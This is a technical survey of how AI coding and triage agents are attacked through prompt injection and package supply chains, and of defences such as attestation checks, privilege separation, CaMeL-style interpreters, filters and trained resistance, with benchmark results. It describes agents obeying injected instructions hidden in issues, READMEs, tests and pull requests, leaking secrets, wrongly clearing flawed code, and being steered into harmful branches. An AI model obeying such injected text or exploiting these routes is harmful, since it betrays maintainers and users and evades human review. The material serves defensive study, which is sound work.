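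### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of popular tools for building websites. One of the packages gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that the attackers used the project's own release pipeline, so every version had a valid attestation. It calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The blog AutoDoc Security Notes adds that all 84 versions appeared within six minutes. Delaying installation of new releases might have helped where checking the attestation did not.

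Three weeks later, attackers compromised at least 32 Red Hat packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, they had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to push commits that bypassed code review. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted the releases because trusted publishing checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch it ran on. The attackers could therefore publish from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch.

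The Red Hat attestations were accurate and named the throwaway branch, but nobody compared that with the branch Red Hat normally releases from. A remediation agent's installer could check in ordinary code whether a release's repository, branch and workflow match those of earlier releases. This check would raise false alarms when a project legitimately moved its code, and it wouldn't catch attackers who released from the usual branch.

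SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to review changes. A rule like that addresses the Red Hat attack more directly than a higher build level would, because the build system worked as intended.

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance. Attackers can also deceive maintainers, a problem that *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) raises about Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. To limit the damage from account takeovers, npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, according to GitHub, which owns npm.

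### How abandoned names opened 1,500 packages to takeover

An attestation is only as reliable as the identity it is based on. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm's trusted publishing had identified some repositories by a name that could pass to a different owner.

Every GitHub repository has a name, made up of its owner and title, and a permanent number that stays the same if the repository is renamed or transferred. GitHub's identity tokens contained both. But according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the number until the repository had published its first version of the package. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it and then renamed or deleted the repository, anyone who claimed the old name could release new versions of the package, because npm matched the name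 without checking that it still belonged to the same repository.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The average package had only several hundred monthly downloads, according to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. Bloom tested the attack from start to finish on a package and repositories it controlled. The resulting release had a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

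GitHub already knew that reused names were dangerous. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that tokens for logging in to cloud services would include permanent numbers, because the new owner of a reused name might otherwise gain access. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages.

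GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes successfully in that time, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the permanent number. This gives attackers much less time to exploit an abandoned name. Zorz points out that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it applied the permanent link to configurations that had published before the change.

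npm also now refuses to let workflows that start on an issue comment publish this way. That is a sensible limit, because strangers can write comments. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cline, whose triage agent started on new issues and had no permission to publish.

A remediation agent could mistake a release hijacked through the npm flaw for the latest fix. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. That package was open to takeover but had not necessarily been taken over.

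### Would an attestation have exposed the Cline release?

A missing attestation was one of the warning signs that Likhith found in the unauthorised Cline release. An installer that refused any release without an attestation when the previous release had one would have blocked it.

Reports disagree about whether Cline already used trusted publishing at the time. Even if it didn't, its earlier releases could have had attestations, because npm has let projects attach them since 2023, two years before it introduced trusted publishing. If the earlier releases had none, a missing attestation would have looked normal.

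The same check would have caught the malicious Axios releases of March 2026, but not the TanStack releases. AutoDoc Security Notes reports that attackers published the Axios releases by hand with a stolen token, whereas genuine ones came through a verified pipeline.

npm plans to stop such tokens from publishing directly. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for tokens that bypass two-factor login. Projects that can't yet use trusted publishing can switch to tokens that only submit a version for review. A maintainer then approves the release with two-factor login, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that approval has to wait for a malware scan. With only a stolen token of this kind, Cline's intruder couldn't have published version 2.3.0.

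The new tokens can still mark versions as deprecated and move the labels that determine which version npm installs by default. Someone who steals one could therefore steer an agent to an old, vulnerable version that the project itself published, and that version's attestation would be valid.

### Checking authors in an issue tracker

Issues have no attestations, but GitHub records which account posted each one and how that account relates to the project. The harness can use this to decide whose text the agent reads, or whose text may start an action.

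A provenance check could also determine which hidden text to remove. Deleting every HTML comment blocks the hidden attacks in the GitHub census, and Nakibly and Babo found one platform that does this. But it also deletes the hidden markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Project owners, members, collaborators and leads wrote 94% of those markers, and the projects' own bots and apps wrote another 3%. Removing only outsiders' hidden text would keep nearly all of them.

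A simple filter that deletes hidden text posted by outsiders would also delete some of the project's own. GitHub lists organisation members who keep their membership private as ordinary contributors, so the filter would delete their markers. Nakibly and Babo identified such people by checking the projects' commit histories. Outsiders also post the project's hidden text whenever they fill in its issue form, so the filter would have to compare text with the project's templates, as the census did, to keep any notes that the project's agent relies on.

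Owning a project also doesn't make someone trustworthy to visitors. A visiting agent that trusted each repository's owner would have accepted all eleven bait issues in the census. In one of the README attacks, the project's lead developer added the injected instruction. An agent's operator should therefore decide which projects to trust, instead of relying on an account's status within whichever project the agent visits.

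The account that posts a text may not belong to the person who wrote it. In the census's game-bot case, the bot filed its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, so the player's hidden request arrived under the bot's name. If the project trusts its bot, an author check would let the request through.

Account age is also a poor guide. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old.

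### Approvals that anyone could type

Checking who wrote a comment matters most when the comment can authorise something. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a change's readiness to merge or a bypassed check. The markers are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment could post an identical one.

These markers are a plausible but undemonstrated weakness. Whether a copied marker would work depends on whether the software or model that reads it checks who posted it. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine the projects' code for such checks, and they observed no attack that copied a marker a project used. The closest case was a forged note to Microsoft's triage agent, but the attacker invented its format.

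Ordinary software, not a language model, reads at least 32 of the 47 markers, so a better model wouldn't help with those. A simple fix is for the script to look up the author's permissions before it acts. A project can also record approvals as GitHub reviews, which store the reviewer's identity separately from the text. Neither measure would help if an attacker had taken over a member's account, as happened at Red Hat.

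### The cost of ignoring strangers

The strictest rule would let an agent read only what project members write. A company whose bug reports come from its own staff might lose little under this rule. In an open-source project, the rule would defeat much of the purpose of a public tracker, which is to let users report problems the maintainers haven't noticed. Someone who finds a serious flaw may never have contacted the project before, and a triage agent that can't read the report can't mark it as urgent.

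Under a less strict rule, a maintainer must approve outsiders' issues before the agent can read them. This review takes up the time that triage agents are supposed to save. The maintainer also has to see the raw text, including hidden comments, and the approval should apply only to that exact version, because GitHub lets people edit an issue after posting it. The harness could store a hash of the approved text and require new approval if the text changes.

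Another option is to let the agent read strangers' reports as evidence but take instructions only from members. The model can't reliably maintain that separation, but the harness can check the author's status in ordinary code and, for example, deny the agent access to secrets whenever its input includes a stranger's text.

Provenance checks therefore help most with altered files and unauthorised releases, and least with text the agent has to read to do its job.

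| Attack route | Useful check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file on its way to the agent | Hash or signature | Cases where the agent has the wrong hash or key |
| A thief publishes with a stolen token | Comparison with earlier attestations | Packages that never had attestations |
| Attackers use a project's own release pipeline | Fixed rules on repository and branch | Releases from the usual branch |
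| Someone registers a package name that a document mentions | Age and past record of the publisher | Patient attackers; a new attestation can be perfectly valid |
| A genuine advisory contains a false claim | None of these | The whole route |
| An outsider imitates an approval marker | Author's permissions | Hijacked member accounts |
| A stranger's issue contains an injected instruction | Restriction to members' text | Any tracker where agents read public reports |
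| A visitor sends a false error report | None; the public key doesn't identify the sender | The whole route |

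## Privilege separation: keeping the reader of untrusted text away from powerful actions

Privilege separation assumes that an agent may obey an injected instruction, and limits what the agent could then do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the underlying rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current models, and recommend building agents that can do less.

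Developers can apply this rule loosely, by removing a few of the agent's tools, or strictly, by tracking every value the agent handles. Stricter designs offer stronger guarantees, but agents built this way often complete fewer tasks.

### Narrow tokens and tools

The loosest approach is least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its job requires. This is awkward for coding agents because one repair may involve reading files, running tests and editing source code. If a single policy covers the whole task, it has to allow all of these actions, and an attacker who injects an instruction can use any of them.

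Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, which divides permissions among several agents. A model first predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions before any agent opens a file. A coordinating agent then gives each sub-agent part of the permissions, and code outside the model checks every tool call against them. If a tampered test prints a request to replace a signing key, the sub-agent that ran the test can't edit the key.

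CapScope was tested on five Python repair tasks, with injected text in places such as the README, source comments and test output. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three simpler set-ups that gave every agent the same permissions. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the others 68 to 72, so the protection had little effect on the number of completed repairs.

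Five tasks are a small sample, and Bouras and colleagues acknowledge gaps. A permitted test command can run any code in the project, and permitted search commands can read files outside an agent's assigned folders. Agents with such permissions therefore need to run in an isolated environment.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

Removing an agent's tools helps less when its main output is a judgement. Isbarov and colleagues, who compared live attacks with simulated ones, also ran eleven named attacks on five GitHub workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each run, their GitInject software created a temporary repository, installed the workflow, submitted the malicious issue or pull request and checked what happened.

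The tests used the vendors' published workflows unchanged, except for Google's, which was switched to a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and counted how many of five ordinary review tasks the agent could still complete.

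| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Keep GitHub's token out of the downloaded project files | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four manipulated judgements, theft of the Gemini key, wasted spending |
| Tool restriction | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four manipulated judgements, wasted spending |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Two attacks in the pull request's text, wasted spending |
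| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None of these nine |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, though the agent could no longer merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One manipulated judgement, wasted spending |
| The same three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of these nine |

The token measure changes one line in the workflow. GitHub's standard step for downloading a project writes the workflow's token into a settings file next to the code, where an agent that can read files can find it. Turning this off had no downside in these tests, so every project should probably do it.

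In four of the attacks, the outsider manipulated the agent's judgement. One pull request added a security module with a flaw, plus an instruction file telling the agent that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude reported the flaw only when the file was absent. Tool restriction had no effect on these attacks because an agent doesn't need a tool to omit a finding. Advisory-only permissions stopped the agent from merging bad code itself, but a maintainer would still receive a review that wrongly cleared it.

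The wasted spending came from very long pull requests. A description can contain up to 65,536 characters, and the project pays for the model to reread them at each step. The researchers put the cost per pull request at $1.11 when the agent complied with a request for a long answer and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, which is mostly a nuisance for a company but could matter to a volunteer. Limiting input length would help, but it would also reject some large genuine contributions.

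The author filter's perfect score is not very informative, because all nine attacks came from outsiders and the filter blocks the agent from running for outsiders. The filter also wouldn't remove a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged. Each combination of attack and model had only five runs, so an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

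### Running the agent without secrets

GitHub's Agentic Workflows product keeps secrets away from the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains the design, which assumes that the agent may try to misuse whatever it can reach.

The agent runs in its own container. A separate proxy holds the key for the model provider, a separate gateway holds the GitHub token, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can contact. By default, the agent can read the repository but can't change it. To post a comment or open a pull request, it adds a request to a queue. After the agent stops, ordinary code compares the queue with a list of allowed operations, applies limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests.

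Other protections are on by default. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows triggered by pull requests ignore those from forks unless the owner allows them. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an automatic scan of the agent's output before any change takes effect. The queue is still being developed, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), dated 1 October, is a working draft.

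This design addresses the weakness that Guan exploited in Copilot, where the credentials were elsewhere on the agent's machine. It still depends on GitHub having hidden every sensitive location, because the agent has read-only access to most of the machine's files so that it can use the installed compilers and scripts.

In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that a public issue steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Posting a comment is a normal use of the queue, and GitHub's checks can limit the number of comments more easily than they can detect confidential information in ordinary prose. It is safer to give an agent that reads public issues no access to private repositories.

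### What the vendors' own examples allow

Projects get these protections only if they choose Agentic Workflows, and many use an agent vendor's own GitHub action instead. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. The vendors publish example workflows, which many users probably copy.

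| Example workflow | Leaves GitHub's token in the project files | What the agent may run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, pull request review | Yes | Commands to view and comment on pull requests |
| Claude, issue triage | Yes | Anything |
| Codex, pull request review | Yes | Whatever Codex's default sandbox permits |
| Gemini, assistant | No | Five commands for reading and printing text |
| Cline, assistant | Yes | Anything |

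Anthropic's action normally runs only for people with write access. Its example workflow for issue triage turns off that restriction, as Cline's maintainers did, so that anyone can start the agent. In the GitInject tests, three Claude models resisted both attacks sent through this workflow. That is reassuring about the models, but the workflow would have done little to contain a successful attack.

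### A reader that returns only fixed fields

In all the workflows above, the model that reads untrusted text also chooses the action to take. A stricter design splits these jobs between a reader, which receives the untrusted text but has no tools that can do harm, and an actor, which has those tools but never receives the text. Willison proposed this design in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

In the strict form of privilege separation, the reader stores each answer in a named variable that the actor can use without seeing its contents. The actor might ask for an email containing the reader's summary, and ordinary software inserts the summary when it sends the email. This works when the actor doesn't need to know what the text says, but a remediation agent usually does, because the report determines what it should fix.

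*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the reader of untrusted text can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain an injected instruction, because an instruction requires free text. The design also limits the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence.

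Much of a triage agent's work fits this format, because the agent can choose a label or severity from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest using a separate reader for each document, so that a malicious report can distort only its own assessment. This is harder to do when looking for duplicates, because the agent finds them by comparing reports.

### One advisory through a separated pipeline

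Suppose the web shop has version 4.1.7 of the file-upload package, and an advisory arrives. The shop could process it in five steps:

1. Ordinary code downloads the advisory and passes its text to the reader.
2. The reader, a model with no tools, secrets or network access, returns a package name, a range of affected versions and a fixed version.
3. Ordinary code checks these values. The name must match a package in the shop's lockfile, which records what the shop has installed. The versions may contain only digits and dots, because some registries allow words in version labels. The fixed version must exist on the shop's usual registry, be newer than the installed one and fall outside the affected range.
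4. An updater, also ordinary code, changes the version in the shop's dependency files. It installs the package and runs the tests in a container without secrets.
5. A separate job, which has a token for opening draft pull requests, accepts the new dependency files and rejects changes to anything else. It writes the description from a template, so the advisory's wording doesn't reach an agent that reviews the change later.

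GitHub's reviewed advisories have structured fields that code could copy without a reader. The reader is useful for records like MITRE's SQLite entry, which gave the product and versions only in its description.

| Value | Source | Label | What the checks establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory text | Anyone who contributed to it | Untrusted | Nothing |
| Package name | Reader | Untrusted | The shop uses a package with this name |
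| Affected range | Reader | Untrusted | The range has a valid format |
| Fixed version | Reader | Untrusted | The version exists and is newer than the shop's |
| Installed version and registry address | The shop's own files | Trusted | No check needed |
| Downloaded package | Its publisher | Untrusted | The file matches the registry's hash |
| Proposed change | Updater | Untrusted | It affects only the dependency files |

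The proposed change is untrusted because a value gets the label of the least trusted input that influenced it. If the shop allowed only trusted values to influence its actions, it could never act on an advisory, since advisories come from outside. It therefore makes one exception, which lets untrusted version numbers change the dependency files in a draft pull request.

Suppose the advisory contains an injected instruction to send the shop's credentials to a stranger. The reader may try to obey, but it has no credentials and no way to send them. It also can't edit source code, change a CI workflow or post a comment. It can only return wrong values. It could name another package that the shop uses, or choose a newer version that an attacker has tampered with. That version's code would run only in the container. The reader could also return nonsense that makes the checks reject a genuine advisory.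 The shop should therefore send rejected advisories to a person instead of discarding them.

A false version range gets past all of these defenses. Suppose the flaw affects every version below 4.2.3, but the advisory says it affects only versions below 4.2.0 and names 4.2.0 as the fix. The reader copies the range correctly. Version 4.2.0 exists, is newer than 4.1.7 and lies outside the stated range, so every check passes. The shop upgrades, the tests pass and the alert closes, but the flaw remains. If the advisory instead said that only versions below 4.1.5 were affected, the shop wouldn't update at all. To catch either error, the shop would have to reproduce the flaw or compare the advisory with the package's source code.

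### Tracking where each value came from

The shop's pipeline has a few fixed steps, so its developers can label every value in advance. Agents that do more varied work need software that assigns and checks the labels while the agents run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this for a two-model agent.

The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. When a step involves untrusted text, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the values that step needs. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against rules that allow or deny the call. An injected instruction can change a value, but it can't add a step to the program,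 because the privileged model wrote the program before the quarantined model read the text.

Privilege separation can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Attack success fell from 41.5% to zero, but task completion fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. CaMeL had three attempts at writing each program instead of the usual ten, but this explains only part of the loss, since CaMeL's developers had reported a completion rate of about 35%.

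CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests omitted CaMeL's rules about who may read what, so these losses come mainly from having to write the program in advance, and strict rules could increase them.

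Repairing software is a poor fit for a program written in advance, because the agent often can't know which file to edit until it has seen a test fail. A Microsoft-led team has built a more flexible system. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, describe a shell that lets an agent choose commands freely and tracks what each command reads. Every file and website has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When a command combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is, and its permitted readers are those who may read every input:

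readers(A and B combined) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Flowsh holds back a command's file changes until the command finishes, then applies them if the labels allow it and asks for approval if they don't. It checks network requests before they leave, because a sent request can't be undone. In the tests, a request could go out if everything the agent had read was trusted, or if the recipient was allowed to read all of it.

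The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge-work tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. In the attacks, they assumed that an outsider took full control of the model as soon as it read the injected text, so the attack results don't depend on how well the model resists injected instructions.

| Set-up | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
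|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Ordinary sandbox with fixed lists of permitted files and sites | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox with a read-only file system | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh, with nobody to approve exceptions | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |
| Flowsh, with a perfect approver | 88.2% | 67.8% | 0 of 45 |

Flowsh is clearly better than the strict sandbox, which made most programming work impossible. But its best results depend on a hypothetical approver who denies everything the attack influenced and approves everything else. Without that approver, the agent completed all 18 runs that involved only trusted data and 12 of 33 runs that involved untrusted data. Nearly all of a remediation agent's work involves untrusted data. One of the knowledge tasks was to fix a bug described in a GitHub issue, but the agent failed it three times even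 with no restrictions, so the study provides little evidence about how Flowsh affects repairs.

The protection also depends on who assigns the labels. For Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues labelled package registries as trusted. A remediation agent using the same labels would trust a malicious package from a public registry.

### Can a separated agent still write patches?

Version numbers may be enough for an upgrade, but a patch for the shop's own code depends on the details in the bug report. Hu and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the reader can pass no information to the actor, with GPT-5.2 on 232 real bugs. The actor fixed none of them. An agent with no protection fixed 61.2% but carried out injected instructions in 97.0% of runs.

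Jacob and colleagues respond that the actor needs the bug's location more than the reporter's words. Their reader studies the report and a copy of the code, then returns the bug type, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious locations by file number and line number. A planning agent that has not seen the report examines those locations and proposes three plans in plain English. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The actor then writes the patch from the location list and the chosen plan. In tests with injected bug reports, the attack success rate fell to zero.

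Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent design is less strict. At each step, its reader can send the actor a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next, and a detector blocks hints that look like injected instructions. The agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and carried out none of the standard injected instructions, at about twice the cost of the unprotected agent.

These hints are free text, so the design reduces the risk of an attack but does not rule it out. When the researchers wrote attacks specifically for Twin Agent, they could make the reader pass on a malicious hint every time, and the actor followed it in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). They repeated each of those 11 cases five times, and every repeat failed. This suggests that success was partly luck, which favours an attacker who can file many issues.

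In both designs, the agent that writes the patch reads the repository directly, so it could still encounter an injected instruction in a third-party package's comments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the agent only a formal description of outside code, with method names limited to 30 characters. That would be safer, but the agent would lose the explanations and examples that make an unfamiliar library usable.

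Jacob and colleagues also do not try to stop attacks that use false information. If a misleading bug report complains about a security check, their reader may correctly give its location, and the actor may then remove the check.

### Hidden links between separated parts

Privilege separation can fail if the separated parts share something the designers overlooked. Cline's triage and release jobs, for example, shared a build cache. GitHub creates a similar problem by routinely leaving a token among the project files.

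Agents can also be linked by the messages they send each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. An injected instruction in the applicant database did not affect the agent that read the database or the one coordinating the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. Sentry's hand-off to Claude Code could fail in the same way.

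The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, separates each request's instruction from its data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter blocks a request if its instruction depends on anything a tool returned. In 949 attack runs for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra protection lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

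The messages between separate CaMeL agents may be a greater risk than the low figure suggests. Every successful attack went through one of these messages, even though the attacks came from a standard benchmark and weren't designed to target them. An attacker who knew the design could target them deliberately.

Flowsh tracks untrusted text that passes between commands through files by storing each file's labels with the file. If a command that has read a stranger's text writes to a folder, a later command that reads the result inherits the untrusted label, even in a new session. This would help with a cache on the same machine. If a cache copies files to another machine, as GitHub's does, it would also have to copy the labels, and the software there would have to check them. It's simpler not to share a cache between jobs that read strangers' text and jobs that publish releases.

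### When a forged verdict opens a gate

Even a perfectly separated reader can cause harm if other software acts on its answer. Suppose the shop's triage agent can return only "urgent", "normal" or "not a bug", and a script closes everything labeled "not a bug". A stranger who gets the agent to give a genuine report that label can get the report closed without breaking any of the rules about types or tools. The same problem arises if a label starts a release or a reviewer's approval allows a merge.

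Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". They don't count it as a failure of CaMeL, because the program already contained both branches and the untrusted text only selected one. That is fair as a definition, but it leaves the developer to ensure that every branch an outsider could select is safe.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check this before the agent acts. It converts the agent's program into a map of every path the program could take and tests the map against written rules. One of their example rules lets the agent disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. The shop could require approval on every path that ends in a merge or a closed security report. If a path breaks the rule, the software shows that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program. The approval must also come from a trusted source,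 or an outsider could forge it.

The shop could also let untrusted verdicts trigger only further checks. A verdict of "urgent" could start an attempt to reproduce the flaw, while "not a bug" would leave the report open until a person or a test confirmed that verdict. Strangers could still waste the shop's time and computing budget, but they couldn't use a forged verdict to remove a real vulnerability from the queue.

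## Filters, trained resistance and human review

Privilege separation makes an agent less useful, so many companies leave its permissions alone and try to stop attacks in other ways. They can filter text before the model reads it, choose a model trained to ignore injected instructions, or have a person check what the agent proposes. Combining these defences helps most when they fail on different attacks.

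### What filters remove or flag

The simplest filters follow fixed rules, such as deleting hidden comments or dropping text from outsiders. Google says the protections in its Gemini assistant include rules that clean up formatting and remove suspicious links. Such rules are predictable but can remove useful material. For example, the links in an advisory often lead to the official patch or a technical explanation, which an agent may need to write a correct fix.

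Other filters are classifiers, models that predict whether a passage contains an injected instruction. Czarniak recommends applying fixed rules first, then a classifier. When a classifier flags a passage, the system can delete it, reject the whole document or alert someone. Deleting text is risky in remediation because the agent may then work from a bug report with a missing step.

Security text is especially hard to classify. Genuine bug reports list commands to run, and an advisory about an AI tool may quote the instruction that hijacked it. After the Trivy compromise, Aqua Security urgently told users to replace their credentials. Many attacks also make urgent requests about credentials, so wording alone is not a reliable way to tell them apart from real warnings.

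Filters do worst when there is no injected instruction to find. When Przymus and colleagues tried filters on 51 misleading bug reports, the best one missed 27 and the worst missed all 51.

They do better against injected instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model, published in September, reports tests with and without "probes", which inspect the results of an agent's tool calls and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which had practised on the same 40 coding scenarios. It made 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for the stronger of two versions of Shade, with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

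| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 and 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 and 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped most of the attempts that would have worked against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. But when an attacker had 200 tries, the probes prevented a successful attack in hardly any scenarios. They cut Sonnet 5's attack success rate by only about a fifth, compared with four fifths for Opus 5. The attacks that fool a resistant model may also be the hardest for a filter to distinguish from ordinary data, or the probes may work less well with Sonnet 5. If the first explanation is right, adding a filter to a well-trained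 model protects it less than the filter's average performance suggests.

These tests measured missed attacks but not false alarms. Zhao and colleagues measured both for a defence they built for OpenClaw, which combined an input filter with a check on each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it intercepted every attack in their benchmark that would otherwise have reached its goal, either blocking the call or sending it to a person. On harmless tasks, it interrupted nine of 899 tool calls (1.00%). However, the researchers designed the defence for this benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. The harmless tasks also included no vulnerability reports, which would probably set off more false alarms.

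The best argument for filters is that they are cheap and a company can add one to an existing agent without giving up any features. They are useful against crude attacks that someone copies into many places. A filter that catches half of these is worth having, as long as nobody gives the agent more permissions because of it.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Model developers can also train a model to resist injections. For Gemini, Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information and place them in realistic tasks. It then fine-tuned Gemini on examples in which the correct response ignored the injection and completed the user's original request. Google DeepMind reports that this lowered the success rate of attacks without significantly affecting Gemini's normal work.

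OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model trains against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Because GPT-Red also supplied the tests, they may resemble the training too closely to show how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

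Gray Swan's benchmark provides an outside comparison. It reuses about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The tested agents write code, call tools or operate a computer, and an attack counts as successful if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. The figures below come from the two companies' system cards and show the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

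| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The test conditions differed slightly. OpenAI's figure for Astra is for a version with safeguards on, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's.

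Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed tests suggest. Fable 5.1, which almost never failed the coding part of Gray Swan's benchmark, failed 56.87% of the time against the stronger Shade. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is fair for a company's private systems but weaker for open-source projects, which often publish the workflow file that sets up their agent. Khan, for example, could test the attack on Cline's triage agent using a copy of its repository.

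Independent tests on live systems also found higher rates, although with older models. In the OpenClaw tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks through links to a malicious repository or package had a high success rate. This route is the closest to a remediation agent's work, but only four cases used it. In the replay of attacks found on GitHub, by contrast, four of five recent models complied with none of them.

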